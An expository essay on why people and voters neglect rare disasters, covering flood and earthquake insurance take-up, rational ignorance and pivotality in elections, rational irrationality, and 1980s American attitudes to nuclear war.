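Suppose that a flood would do $100,000 of damage to a family's house. The chance of a flood is 1% a year if the house is in the floodplain and zero otherwise. The family knows that a subsidised policy covering the whole loss costs $500 a year, wherever the house is. Finding out whether the house is in the floodplain takes time worth $50. The family thinks the probability that the house is in the floodplain is *q*. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the family cares only about the average amount of money it ends up with.

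In the floodplain, the policy costs $500 and saves an expected $1,000. Searching is therefore worth $500*q* − $50 in the first year, and buying immediately is worth $1,000*q* − $500.

| Family's initial estimate that the house is in the floodplain | Ignore insurance | Search, then decide | Buy immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | −$25 | −$450 |
| 30% | $0 | $100 | −$200 |
| 95% | $0 | $425 | $450 |

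Searching is not worthwhile if the family puts the chance that its house is in the floodplain below 10%, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood each year. Above 90%, the family is sure enough to buy insurance without checking. If the house is in the floodplain but the family's initial estimate is 5%, it gives up $500 a year and never finds out. This is a simple case of the no-attention condition in rational inattention theory.

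The threshold falls if the family dislikes risk. If it would pay $1,500 a year to eliminate the risk of living in the floodplain, searching is worthwhile once its estimated chance of being there exceeds 5%. The threshold falls much further if the family plans to stay in the house, because one search is useful for years. The policy in the original example would save a family in the floodplain $5,000 over ten years, ignoring interest, so searching would be worthwhile at any estimate above 1%. A family that thought it had a 30% chance of being in the floodplain would then skip the search only if it cost more than $1,500.

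People who trusted insurers would not need to search for the probability of a disaster, because premiums carry information about it. A risk-averse person who believed that competition kept prices reasonable could just buy insurance. Kunreuther and Pauly acknowledge that most people don't behave this way. They suggest that many expect to be overcharged, and that a persistent sales agent may confirm this suspicion because buyers can infer that premiums pay the agent's commission.

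The history of house insurance gives their theory some support. In the 1930s, American insurers began to sell an extension to fire policies that covered tornadoes, hail and other perils. Few people bought it until a hurricane struck New England in 1938, after which many banks required it for a mortgage. The extension later became part of the standard policy. Kunreuther and Pauly report that most homeowners now buy the standard policy even when no lender insists, although expenses and profit make up 30% or more of the premium. Most don't buy flood or earthquake cover, which they have to consider separately. A combined policy lets a household deal with many dangers in a single search, and a loss from at least one of them is more likely than a loss from any particular one. But people may also buy the combined policy because they like the feeling of being covered against everything, not because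 it saves effort.

### What happens after a flood

If the effort of thinking about the danger keeps households from buying insurance, more of them should buy it when something brings the danger to mind. Justin Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) found that flood insurance take-up in the United States jumps after a flood and then falls back. Little else changes at the same time. The federal government sets the premiums and does not raise a house's premium because the house has flooded, and public maps show which properties are in the floodplain.

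Gallagher's 2013 manuscript covers floods between 1990 and 2007 for which the president declared a disaster. Compared with the year before the flood, communities that were hit had 8% more flood insurance policies per person in the year of the flood and 9% more a year later. The increase then shrank, and after nine years it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same thing happened when a community flooded again.

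These percentage increases are relative to a small starting share. In a town where 10% of households had a policy, a 9% increase would bring the share to 10.9%. A local flood draws more attention to the risk than most leaflets could, yet about nine in ten households would still be uninsured. Perhaps the flood removed only part of the effort of considering insurance, since people still had to look up their own risk and the price. If not, something else kept most of them from buying.

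Television news about floods also increased insurance coverage. Communities that escaped a flood but shared a television market with a flooded one had about 3% more flood insurance policies for the next five years, roughly a third of the increase in flooded communities. Local stations in markets where a flood occurred aired more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations in other markets. Within a market, the response did not weaken with distance from the flood. This fits rational inattention well, because the news reached people who would not have looked up their flood risk themselves.

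However, people responded about as strongly to floods in places with a different flood history from their own as to floods in the most similar county. They may have been saving effort by not asking how relevant each flood was. Availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, could also explain this response.

The effort that attention takes is a weaker explanation for why take-up falls again. A household that has looked up its risk and chosen a policy has already done most of the work, and only has to pay when its insurer sends a renewal notice each year. If the policy was worth having a year after the flood, it should still be worth having five years later.

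Gallagher simulated households that learn from every flood in their county since 1958 and give each one equal weight. One more flood should change these households' estimates of flood risk only modestly, and the change should fade slowly. The actual jump in insurance purchases after a flood was larger and faded faster than that. The simulation fitted better when households gave less weight to older floods, as they would if they forgot them or wrongly thought them irrelevant.

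An explanation closer to rational inattention is that newcomers may not know about floods before they arrived, and may reasonably decide that the town's history is too much trouble to look up. Gallagher could match the data without assuming any forgetting, by simulating residents who knew only about floods since their arrival. Take-up also fell faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, but the rate of decline did not differ significantly between counties with more people moving in and those with fewer. He could not observe whether the people who dropped their policies had moved away. Gallagher (2014) points out in an article for the London School of Economics that homeowners neglect old floods even though detailed maps summarise the risk, so newcomers don't need to study the town's history to learn their risk.

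### Making it easier to find out or to buy

When researchers ask people why they haven't prepared, many mention a lack of time. *Applying behavioural insights to support flood resilience* (Behavioural Insights Team and WPI Economics, 2021) found that lack of time and knowledge was the most significant barrier to making a household flood plan, ahead of an aversion to thinking about flooding. But people may say this when they have other reasons, so researchers can learn more by making preparation easier and seeing what people do.

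*Does Good News Wash out the Bad?* (Conell-Price and Mulder, 2025) reports an experiment from the spring of 2021 in which 414 American homeowners saw a flood-risk assessment of their own property. Another 243 saw only a general statement that their property had some chance of flooding, and 227 saw no information. The assessment stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds, so the homeowners did not have to search for it. Of those who saw the assessment, homeowners whose own estimates had been higher lowered them, while those whose estimates had been lower hardly changed them.

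The homeowners who received good news used the assessment, so it can't have been too hard to understand, and effort was probably not the main obstacle for those who received bad news. The people who underestimated their risk were already more confident, and confident people should revise their beliefs less, but Conell-Price and Mulder found no evidence that these homeowners had better private information or had adapted their houses. The researchers did not observe purchases, but they predicted from the homeowners' beliefs that voluntary take-up would fall by more than five percentage points among those at lower risk. Free information made some homeowners' estimates more accurate but did little for the group most likely to be underinsured.

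California reduced a different part of the effort by sparing owners the need to think of earthquake cover themselves or find a specialist seller. In 1985, according to Kunreuther and Pauly, the state began to require home insurers to offer earthquake cover too. Most of this cover now comes from the California Earthquake Authority, which sells it through member companies to people who already have a residential policy, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Insurance* (2024). Forty years after the law passed, about 85% of homeowners' policies still had no earthquake cover. Take-up might have been even lower without the law, but not knowing where to buy a policy probably isn't what stops most of these owners.

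A default had a much larger effect. *Encouraging Resiliency With Auto-Enrollment in Supplemental Flood Insurance Coverage* (Conell-Price, 2021) describes a study by Conell-Price, Kunreuther and Carolyn Kousky of customers buying flood insurance from a private company. For an extra $35 a year, customers could get up to $10,000 towards rebuilding with flood-resistant materials. About 12% bought this extra cover when they had to ask for it, compared with about 35% when the company included it unless they opted out. The company assigned customers to the two versions by region and date rather than at random, so the researchers used sales from before the change to adjust for differences between regions.

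Only $35 was at stake, and half an hour of comparing building materials could easily have been more effort than that was worth, so avoiding the effort is a plausible reason for the large response. But customers may also have taken the default as a recommendation or failed to notice the charge. They had also already decided to insure against floods, so the result doesn't show how a default would affect people who had never considered flood insurance. Nor does it show how a default would affect choices about a policy that costs hundreds of dollars more.

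A trial in health insurance produced a much smaller response. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Increasing health insurance enrollment among uninsured Americans* describes a trial with 811,795 people who had opened an account on the federal insurance website but had not enrolled. Letters encouraging them to enrol raised enrolments by 7.15%, or 1,924 people, about one for every 420 in the trial. Health insurance is a different product, but these people had already shown some interest, so a letter should have been more likely to persuade them than to persuade a homeowner who had never thought about floods.

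### Other reasons for going without

The search model takes the household's initial estimate as given, and a low estimate can come from wishful thinking. The National Science Foundation's *U.S. Still Plagued by Low Rates of Disaster Insurance Coverage* (1997) describes Kunreuther's research, which found that most people are reluctant to buy disaster insurance because they believe disasters won't happen to them. The effort of checking may keep this belief in place by making it seem pointless to check, but that effort did not create the belief. Conell-Price and Mulder's results suggest that the belief can also survive when checking takes no effort.

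People may also treat small probabilities as zero. Like a search cost, this creates a threshold below which they ignore a danger. In the search model, a larger loss can make up for a lower probability, but someone who rounds the probability to zero will ignore the danger however large the loss is. *Preference for Insuring Against Probable Small Losses* describes laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, which fits rounding to zero better than the search model. Kunreuther and Pauly also cite an experiment in which people rated the safety of a chemical plant no differently when the stated risk was 1 in 100,000 than when it was 1 in 10 million.

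Many people can use a small probability sensibly once they have it. Kunreuther and Pauly's *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events* describes an online experiment in which participants learned the probability of a hurricane and the size of the loss without having to search. With this information, 63% made choices consistent with expected utility theory and 37% did not. For people like the 63%, the effort of finding the numbers could be a real obstacle outside the experiment.

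Going uninsured could be reasonable for a household that expects government aid. In the floodplain example, a family that expected the government to pay more than half of its losses would gain less than $500 a year from the policy, so it would have no reason to buy it or to search. In the United States, a presidential disaster declaration gives residents access to low-interest loans and to cash for temporary and emergency expenses, which is far less than an insurance policy would pay to rebuild a house. *Flood risk and the U.S. housing market* suggests that households may wrongly expect this aid to be enough. They may also keep this mistaken belief through inattention, because someone who counts on aid sees little point in reading about the rules for it.

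Limited liability also matters for owners with large mortgages. An owner who has little of her own money in the house can stop paying the mortgage after a disaster and leave the lender with much of the loss. She may have little reason to insure even if she has thought carefully about floods. *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand* finds that low home equity can distort demand for disaster insurance, and that flood insurance take-up rose and fell with American house prices.

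Price explains some of the remaining gap. In the years Gallagher studied, most homeowners paid 30% to 40% more for flood insurance than their expected damage, though owners of houses built before 1975 generally paid about the expected amount. The National Academies cite a 1983 estimate, based on data from 1978 to 1982, that a 10% increase in the premium reduces the number of policies by about 3.8%. If that relationship held for much larger changes, halving the price would raise take-up from 4% of homeowners to only a little over 5%. Price may matter more for earthquakes. Californian homeowners pay an average of $1.62 a year for each $1,000 of earthquake cover, so for someone who cared only about average costs, the cover would be worth buying only if they expected the equivalent of a total loss at least once every 600 years or so. Some owners have probably considered the risk and decided that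 the policy is poor value, so being uninsured doesn't always mean neglecting the risk.

The effort of looking into insurance probably explains a minority of the neglect. It best explains why people who are nearly sure they are safe do not insure, and why people pass up small additions such as the $35 cover. It is a poor explanation for a household that has reason to worry and could save hundreds of dollars a year, because an evening's search takes little effort compared with ten years of savings. It is hard to call ignorance a rational choice for people who have never thought of insurance, because they have not weighed the effort of looking against the benefit, though counting them would make the share larger.

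## Voters who reward disaster relief but not preparation

Households can buy their own insurance, but they depend mostly on governments for flood walls, warning systems and firefighter training. Most people influence governments only by voting. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation.

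Their data cover the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost every American county. For each county, they added up the damage from natural disasters and the federal money spent on relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. From 1985 to 2004, disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year. The federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

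Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself across elections and adjusted for national swings. When relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the county's vote. They also estimated that a 1% increase in relief spending across the whole country, about $122 million, would win the party about 4,500 votes, or one for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although the margins of error do not rule out a small reward, probably no more than about 15% of the reward for relief.

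They also estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, reduced disaster damage over the next four-year election cycle by about $49 million, or $7.37 per dollar spent. Protection lasts longer than four years, so they put the total saving at about $15 per dollar, assuming the protection weakens by 6% a year and discounting future savings by 4% a year. These figures are rough. The margin of error for the $7.37 estimate runs from about $1.60 to $13, and an additional dollar might save less than the average dollar because governments may already have paid for the most urgent projects.

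Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only disaster relief that went directly to individuals. Attention costs could explain why voters reward relief rather than preparedness, which is more useful. Someone who receives a cheque learns about it without trying, but she would have to go looking to learn that engineers have widened a channel upstream, and she will never see the flood that the channel prevents. Self-interest could also explain the pattern, since a cheque benefits her alone, unlike a cleared road. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness that benefited them privately.

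Voters did not reward even large preparedness projects, which should be easier to notice. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief over the whole three years, so voters were not short-sighted in the usual sense.

### One vote in 60 million

Anthony Downs explained in 1957 why a sensible voter might not look into such things. Larcinese, in *Redistribution with Rationally Informed Voters*, summarises the reasoning: someone with little reason to vote also has little reason to learn about the candidates, so one should expect "rational ignorance" as well as "rational abstention". In its simplest form, the gain from being informed is

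G = pD − c

Here *p* is pivotality, the probability that one person's vote decides the outcome. *D* is how much better off the voter would be if the better candidate won, and *c* is the cost of learning which candidate that is. The formula assumes that she would choose wrongly without the information. If the information only raises her chance of choosing the better candidate by Δ*q*, the net gain is *p*Δ*qD* − *c*, where *p*Δ*qD* is the value of information from earlier.

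Becoming well informed can take a lot of time and effort. According to Gibbons, in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, a well-informed voter arguably needs to know what the candidates propose, what their policies would do, and which past successes and failures the government caused. She then has to analyse and evaluate all of this. She can save time by following a party or a commentator she trusts, but finding a reliable one also takes work.

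In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 presidential election. This happens only if the voter's state is tied and its electoral votes are needed to win nationally. They used 10,000 simulated elections from a forecast based on late-October polls. For each state, they counted how often the other states left the national result close enough for that state's electoral votes to matter, then estimated the chance of an exact tie in those cases.

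California's 55 electoral votes had an 18% chance of being crucial, but even if they were, the chance of a tie among the state's millions of voters was only about 1 in 100 million. New Hampshire had less than a 1% chance of being crucial, but if it was, the chance of a tie there was 1 in 70,000. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that a single vote would decide the election. That chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Hampshire and three other closely fought states, closer to 1 in a billion in New York, California and Texas, and 1 in 60 million for the average voter.

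Suppose that a voter would be $10,000 better off if the better candidate won. If her vote had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, even information that was certain to correct her vote would be worth only a sixtieth of a cent to her. To justify an hour of reading that she values at $20, the better candidate's victory would have to be worth $1.2 billion to her personally. In New Hampshire, where the chance is 1 in 10 million, it would still have to be worth $200 million.

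The chance that one vote decides the outcome varies between elections, but not enough to give a selfish voter much reason to become informed. In *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, Eric Neyman put it at about 1 in 3 million in Pennsylvania, the state most likely to decide that election. He repeated the estimate a week before the vote and got about 1 in 1 million. Even then, an hour's reading would have been worth $20 only to someone who personally had $20 million at stake.

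A vote can also matter without deciding who wins. Gelman (2016) recommends voting even in safe states, because one more vote might move the rounded national result from 50–50 to 51–49 and affect how strong a mandate the winner seems to have. But each voter's share of this benefit is also tiny.

### Voters who care about strangers

Downs's conclusion depends heavily on how much voters care about other people. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in "Voting as a Rational Choice" (2007) that in a larger electorate each vote is less likely to decide the result, but the result affects more people, and these two effects roughly cancel out. Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008) quotes a short version of the argument.

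Suppose, for example, polls leave a candidate's share of the vote equally likely to fall anywhere between 45% and 55%. With a million voters, her total could be any of about 100,000 numbers, so the chance of a tie is about 1 in 100,000. With 100 million voters, there are about 10 million possible totals, and the chance falls to about 1 in 10 million. But 100 times as many people benefit if the better candidate wins. If her victory is worth $100 to each voter, the expected benefit of one vote to all voters together is about $1,000 in both cases.

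Let α be the weight that a voter gives to a dollar for a stranger compared with a dollar for herself, N the number of people affected, and *b* the average benefit to each. The gain from learning becomes

G = pΔq(D + αNb) − c

As the population grows, *p* shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, so pαNb stays about the same. The voter's own stake, pD, shrinks towards zero.

The table applies this to a country of 300 million people in which electing the better candidate is worth $100 to each person. It assumes that an evening's reading would raise the voter's chance of picking that candidate from 60% to 80%, and leaves out the value of the time spent reading.

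| Where she votes | Pivotality | Strangers count for 1% | Strangers count for 10% | Strangers count fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely fought state | 1 in 10 million | $6 | $60 | $600 |
| Average for the country | 1 in 60 million | $1 | $10 | $100 |
| Safe state | 1 in a billion | $0.06 | $0.60 | $6 |

A voter who values the evening at $50 should spend it reading if she lives in a closely fought state, even if she values a stranger's dollar only a tenth as much as her own. If she lives in a safe state, she should not, even if she is a perfect altruist. Gelman and colleagues compare a vote in a close state to a lottery ticket that might improve the lives of hundreds of millions of people, but they accept that voters in safe states need some other reason to vote.

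One reply is that people give strangers less weight than this. At a weight of 1%, nobody in the table should give up the evening. Other people may treat a probability of 1 in 60 million as zero, as some homeowners seem to do with the risk of a flood. They would then calculate an expected benefit of zero, even across 300 million people.

People may also vote for reasons unrelated to changing the result, such as expressing loyalty to a party. How much they read about the candidates can hint at their reasons. If the other votes are tied, a voter who is 60% likely to pick the better candidate improves on a coin toss by 10 percentage points. Reading that raised her accuracy to 80% would add another 20 points, twice as much as the vote itself. Someone who votes to help others but won't spend as long reading as she spends at the polling station must think she already knows enough, expect to learn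 little from reading, or have some other reason to vote.

A sense of duty could motivate both voting and becoming informed. In *Ethical Voters and Costly Information Acquisition*, Feddersen and Sandroni (2006) model people who inform themselves because they think it is the right thing to do. A duty to vote is easier to fulfil, though, because it only requires casting a ballot, while nobody can say exactly when a voter has read enough.

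Altruistic voters also need to be able to work out which policy helps. On a hard question, Δq in the formula may be close to zero, however much the voter cares. Gibbons reports an argument by Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman that voting to benefit others is rational only for a small group of unusually well-informed people. The argument supports staying ignorant only if study would teach the voter little, because otherwise her present ignorance is a reason to study.

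The altruism argument is also weaker for disaster preparedness alone than for the whole election. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra $1 per American spent on preparedness would bring a net benefit of about $4 billion, or $14 per person. If the two candidates differed only on this, the evening's reading would be worth about $14 to an average voter who valued strangers' welfare as much as their own, and $1.40 to one who valued it 10% as much. Neither amount justifies giving up an evening worth $50. But for a much larger disaster, where the policy could prevent 100 times as much harm, the reading would be worth $140 even to the second voter.

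### How an ignorant electorate can choose well

An electorate can choose well even if each voter knows very little. In *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* (2003, final version 2006), Martinelli agrees with Downs that each voter's learning falls towards zero as the number of voters grows. But he shows that the result can still be likely to suit the majority, because many slightly informed votes add up.

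Suppose that each of a million voters has a 50.1% chance of choosing the better policy, and that their mistakes are independent. On average, 501,000 choose correctly, and the actual number typically differs from that by only about 500. The majority is therefore right about 98% of the time.

The result depends on how much effort it takes to learn anything at all. If there is a fixed minimum, however small, then in a large enough electorate nobody will make the effort, and the outcome is random. But if a voter can learn something with almost no effort, such as by glimpsing a headline in a shop, doing so can be worthwhile even though their vote hardly matters. The ballot paper also supplies some information, and *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?* notes that voters in partisan elections learn the candidates' party affiliation without any effort.

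How well the electorate chooses then depends on how quickly the effort of learning rises from zero. In a simple version of the model with *n* voters, the majority's chance of choosing correctly depends on x√n, where *x* is the amount by which each voter's own chance of choosing correctly exceeds one half. A voter's chance of casting the deciding vote falls in proportion to 1/√n, and she learns until the effort of learning a little more equals its expected benefit.

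If the cost of learning rises with *x*², then *x* also falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, so *x*√*n* stays constant and the majority never becomes certain to be right. If the cost rises with *x*³, so that learning a little takes even less effort, *x* falls more slowly, *x*√*n* keeps growing, and the majority becomes almost certain to be right. Martinelli concludes that "rationally ignorant" voters are consistent with a well-informed electorate.

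Real voters have much less reason to learn than the voters in this calculation. If 130 million people each voted by tossing a coin, the chance of a tie would be about 1 in 14,000. That is about 4,000 times Gelman and colleagues' estimate for the average American voter, because real elections usually have a favourite.

It matters even more that voters make their mistakes independently. If a shared misconception reduced each voter's chance of being right from 50.1% to 49%, a million voters would almost certainly choose the worse policy. Voters are likely to share mistakes about rare disasters, because a long quiet period looks the same to everyone. *Costly information acquisition. Better to toss a coin* (2014) proves that majority voting can also fail to combine voters' information when some are more skilled than others. Its two partial remedies are to educate voters as the population grows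 or to let only the most competent vote.

A voter might leave a decision to others who are well informed. Heese, in *On Political Information and Culture*, finds that learning by others can also give a voter more reason to learn. For example, if nobody studies a proposed flood wall and everyone assumes it is a waste of money, the vote will be lopsided and no single ballot will matter. If some people study it and change their minds, the vote becomes closer, which gives others more reason to study it too. Two similar electorates could therefore settle into different habits, one attentive and the other inattentive.

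### Why politicians court the people who notice

In "Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters", Filip Matějka and Guido Tabellini model voters who pay most attention to policies that affect them strongly. Candidates in the model therefore compete hardest for the people who will notice. As a result, small groups and people with extreme preferences gain influence, and governments spend too little on public goods.

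Suppose a government can either give $10,000 each to 1,000 farmers after a drought or build a reservoir worth $20 to each of a million residents. The reservoir is worth twice as much in total. But if 90% of the farmers notice their payment and only one resident in a thousand notices the reservoir, voters notice $9 million of benefits from the payments and $20,000 from the reservoir. A politician who wants votes will choose the payments. Voters need not be foolish for this to happen, and it matches Healy and Malhotra's finding that only direct payments win votes.

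Sean Gailmard and John Patty offer a rival explanation in "Preventing Prevention" (2019). In their account, voters are rational and want protection, but politicians know more than voters about whether it is needed. When a politician spends on prevention, voters cannot tell whether he is responding to a real danger or has some private reason to spend.

Voters' suspicion of politicians can discourage prevention. In a hypothetical example, voters think that 80% of politicians are honest and that there is a 10% chance that the river is dangerous. Honest politicians build a flood wall only if the river is dangerous, while dishonest ones always build one because the contractors are their friends. If a politician builds a wall, voters should cut their estimate that he is honest from 80% to about 29%. An honest politician who wants to keep his job may therefore leave a dangerous river alone. Relief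 after a flood raises less suspicion because everyone can see the damage.

In this example, voters have followed the news about the wall and drawn the right conclusion from it. Believable evidence about the river would help, but more publicity about the spending would not. If rational ignorance is the main problem instead, clear publicity about the wall should help too.

Events after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005 are compatible with both explanations, because the disaster drew voters' attention to levees and also showed them that politicians had not invented the danger. Experts had been warning of severe flooding in California's Central Valley, but Healy and Malhotra report that large-scale action came only after Katrina. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. In Los Angeles County, 67% voted for it even though the county would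 gain little directly, which is some evidence against the view that voters reward only what benefits them personally.

The interest did not last in New Orleans itself. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. Some of the fall is because the second question counted only residents' top concern, while the first counted their top two priorities.

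In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses and leaders on preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote share changed 1.9 percentage points more favourably in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this only as a hint that voters will reward preparation they can see, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

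### Do people learn more when more is at stake?

Downs's theory implies that people will learn more if learning brings them a larger benefit. Markus Prior and Arthur Lupia tested this in "Money, Time, and Political Knowledge" (2008), a survey of more than 1,200 Americans. They offered some people money for correct answers to political questions and gave others more time. These changes increased the number of correct answers by 11% to 24%. Some of the ignorance that surveys find therefore comes from a lack of effort, but much of it remains when people are offered small rewards. The experiment tested simple facts, and finding an official's name is much easier than judging whether a levee is high enough.

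Victoria Shineman ran a different test by paying people to vote in a San Francisco election. In this field experiment, published in 2018, she found that encouraging people to vote also led them to become better informed. The payment didn't make anyone's vote more likely to decide the election, and nobody had to learn anything to receive it. Downs's formula can explain part of the effect, because information about candidates is useless to someone who doesn't vote. But one vote is so unlikely to decide a city election that the information would usually still have very little practical value to a selfish voter. People may have informed themselves out of pride or duty, because they didn't want to cast a foolish vote.

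One vote can be much more likely to decide a laboratory election than a large public one. If everyone else votes at random, one vote has a 50% chance of being decisive in a group of three and a 31% chance in a group of seven. Jens Großer and Michael Seebauer used groups of these sizes in "The Curse of Uninformed Voting" (2016). Everyone in a group wanted the same result, and each person could buy an imperfect clue about which option was better. People bought clues more often when they could abstain than when they had to vote, but many who could abstain still voted without buying one.

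These results count against low pivotality as a complete explanation, since many people voted uninformed even when their votes had a good chance of mattering. They also suggest that making people vote doesn't necessarily make them learn, whereas Shineman's encouragement apparently did. But none of these groups voted in conditions close to those of a national election, and we can infer little from comparing pivotalities of 50% and 31% about what people do when it is 1 in 60 million.

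Outside the laboratory, voting can be compared with moving house. Someone who moves to a town with better schools or flood defences is certain to get them, but someone who votes for them almost certainly makes no difference. Gibbons describes Ilya Somin's argument that people therefore have much more reason to inform themselves when they choose where to live than when they vote, and thinks much of the evidence supports it. A person who moves also has more at stake in that particular place and may find it easier to learn about, so the chance of affecting the outcome is not the only difference.

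### Ignorance that nobody chose

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman rejects the idea that voters choose to be ignorant. He argues that most people have never considered the odds that their vote will decide an election, so those odds cannot be their reason for staying uninformed. He points out that people who don't register to vote seldom say it's because one vote makes no difference. Friedman and others call the alternative "radical ignorance", in which people don't know they are missing something.

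Some voters may overrate their influence. Suppose a woman believes she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding an election whose outcome is worth $10,000 to her. Information that was certain to correct her vote would seem worth $10 to her. If she won't spend ten minutes on it, the reason isn't that she thinks her vote is too unlikely to matter. People who overrate their influence should learn more, so their ignorance is harder for Downs to explain.

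Gibbons argues that both sides are partly right. Someone who hears colleagues mention a candidate's economic plan and decides not to look it up is ignorant by choice. But most people have never heard of the philosophical debate over the Lockean proviso, a condition on when people may claim unowned things as property, so they can't have chosen not to read about it. The same person can be ignorant in both ways about different subjects.

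He also denies that a rational choice has to be conscious. People respond to incentives without calculating, and someone may have learned from experience that reading about politics rarely gets her anything. On this view, her ignorance can be rational even if she is unaware of it. This answers Friedman's point about the odds, but it risks making the theory impossible to refute, because any ignorance could be an unconscious response to some incentive. Testing whether ignorance responds to incentives requires a change in those incentives.

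Even that test has limits. Gibbons points out that money can also overcome radical ignorance, because an offer to pay people for passing a civics exam shows them that there is something to learn. To do this, the offer has to be specific. Someone who moves to a new town has good reason to ask about its schools but may never ask about an upstream dam she doesn't know exists. Learning can also be too hard for incentives to help much, as when people try to predict the effects of a complicated policy.

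Gibbons uses "rational" more broadly than Downs did. He applies it to people who avoid politics because it makes them anxious, and to people who avoid facts that conflict with opinions they find useful. Their choices may serve their aims, but they are motivated avoidance rather than a way to save effort.

It seems plausible that voters are radically ignorant of the details of disaster preparedness, but less plausible that they are radically ignorant of the danger. Few Americans could have known that federal preparedness spending fell from 28 cents for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election, but everyone knows that hurricanes happen. A voter who remembers the last hurricane could at least wonder what the government is doing about the next one, and letting that question drop is something like a choice.

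### Comfortable beliefs at almost no cost

The economist Bryan Caplan extended Downs's reasoning from ignorance to false beliefs, in a theory he calls rational irrationality. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he argues that people enjoy some beliefs and hold on to them more readily when being wrong does them little harm. A false political belief does the believer almost no harm, because it affects her mainly through her single vote.

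Suppose a man likes to believe that engineers have made the local river safe, and would give up $5 a year rather than doubt it. If the belief leads him to vote against a flood wall that would save him $10,000, and his vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, the belief costs him an expected 10 cents. By his own standards, he is better off keeping it. If thousands of his neighbours reason the same way, the town doesn't build the wall.

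A voter loses little by holding a false belief about flood risk, because his vote is very unlikely to decide the election. This doesn't explain why he holds that particular belief, since he would lose just as little by believing that the river will flood every spring. His choice depends on what he finds pleasant, flattering or useful among his friends. Rational irrationality therefore draws on both economic and psychological explanations of neglect.

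Gibbons regards it as a theory of irrationality rather than ignorance, since someone can know a great deal about politics and still reason badly. But he allows that it may explain why people are selectively ignorant. He cites evidence that some people give up a chance to win money rather than read political views opposed to their own, which is a clear case of motivated avoidance.

A man who has never studied the river should have a weak opinion about it and change it when a neighbour shows him the flood map, whereas a man who enjoys believing that the river is safe may be confident and find fault with the map. If Caplan is right, the second man will become more careful when he buys a house on the bank, because he could now lose the house if he is wrong. But many floodplain households have no insurance, which suggests that some people go on believing they are safe even when they could lose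 their homes.

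## Americans and nuclear war in the 1980s

Unlike families in a floodplain who go on believing they are safe, most Americans in the 1980s expected a nuclear war to kill them, and many thought one could well happen in their lifetimes. Yet they seldom thought about it, and hardly any of them did anything to prevent it.

Psychologists largely agreed on these facts but disagreed about the reason. Some thought that people suppressed a fear too great to live with. Others thought that most people had no great fear to suppress, because they rarely thought about nuclear war and saw no way to prevent it.

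### What people told researchers

The social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies, mainly surveys of adults, in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). The table gives the typical responses from the early 1980s.

| Subject | Typical response |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war within ten years | About a quarter thought it very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely |
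| Nuclear war within their lifetimes | On average, a one in three chance in Pittsburgh and one in two in Chicago |
| Their own chance of surviving it | Poor, according to about 70% |
| Feelings | Fear, terror and worry when asked, but little worry day to day |
| A freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers | 77% in favour |
| Letters, petitions, donations or joining a campaign | Most people did none of these |

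Most of these beliefs had changed little since 1945, but Americans had become more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war. In the 1950s, only about 40% rated their own chances as poor, and 68% thought the military could protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage.

Together, the answers imply that people thought they had about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Fiske notes that most people would be very upset if a doctor gave them similar odds. The comparison is a little unfair, because the risk of death from a dangerous cancer is usually concentrated in a few years, whereas a one in three chance spread evenly over 40 years is about 1% a year. But even 1% is far higher than a healthy young adult's usual annual risk of death.

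People may not have held these estimates firmly, since answering an interviewer takes little effort and some people say "one in two" when they mean they have no idea. But so many people expected to die if war came that ignorance of the consequences cannot explain why they did so little.

### Psychic numbing

Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist at Yale, interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and concluded that they had carried on by shutting down their feelings. He called this "psychic numbing" and argued that Americans who had never seen a nuclear explosion were doing something similar. The historian Paul Boyer sets out the theory in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984).

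According to Lifton, people can accept their own deaths partly because they expect to live on through their children, their work or nature. The prospect of nuclear war takes away this comfort because it could destroy all of these. People therefore push what they know out of mind. To go about business as usual, Lifton wrote, "one has to deaden one's feelings about what one knows". He thought the fear persisted unconsciously, and he suspected that it influenced short-lived relationships and the revival of the occult.

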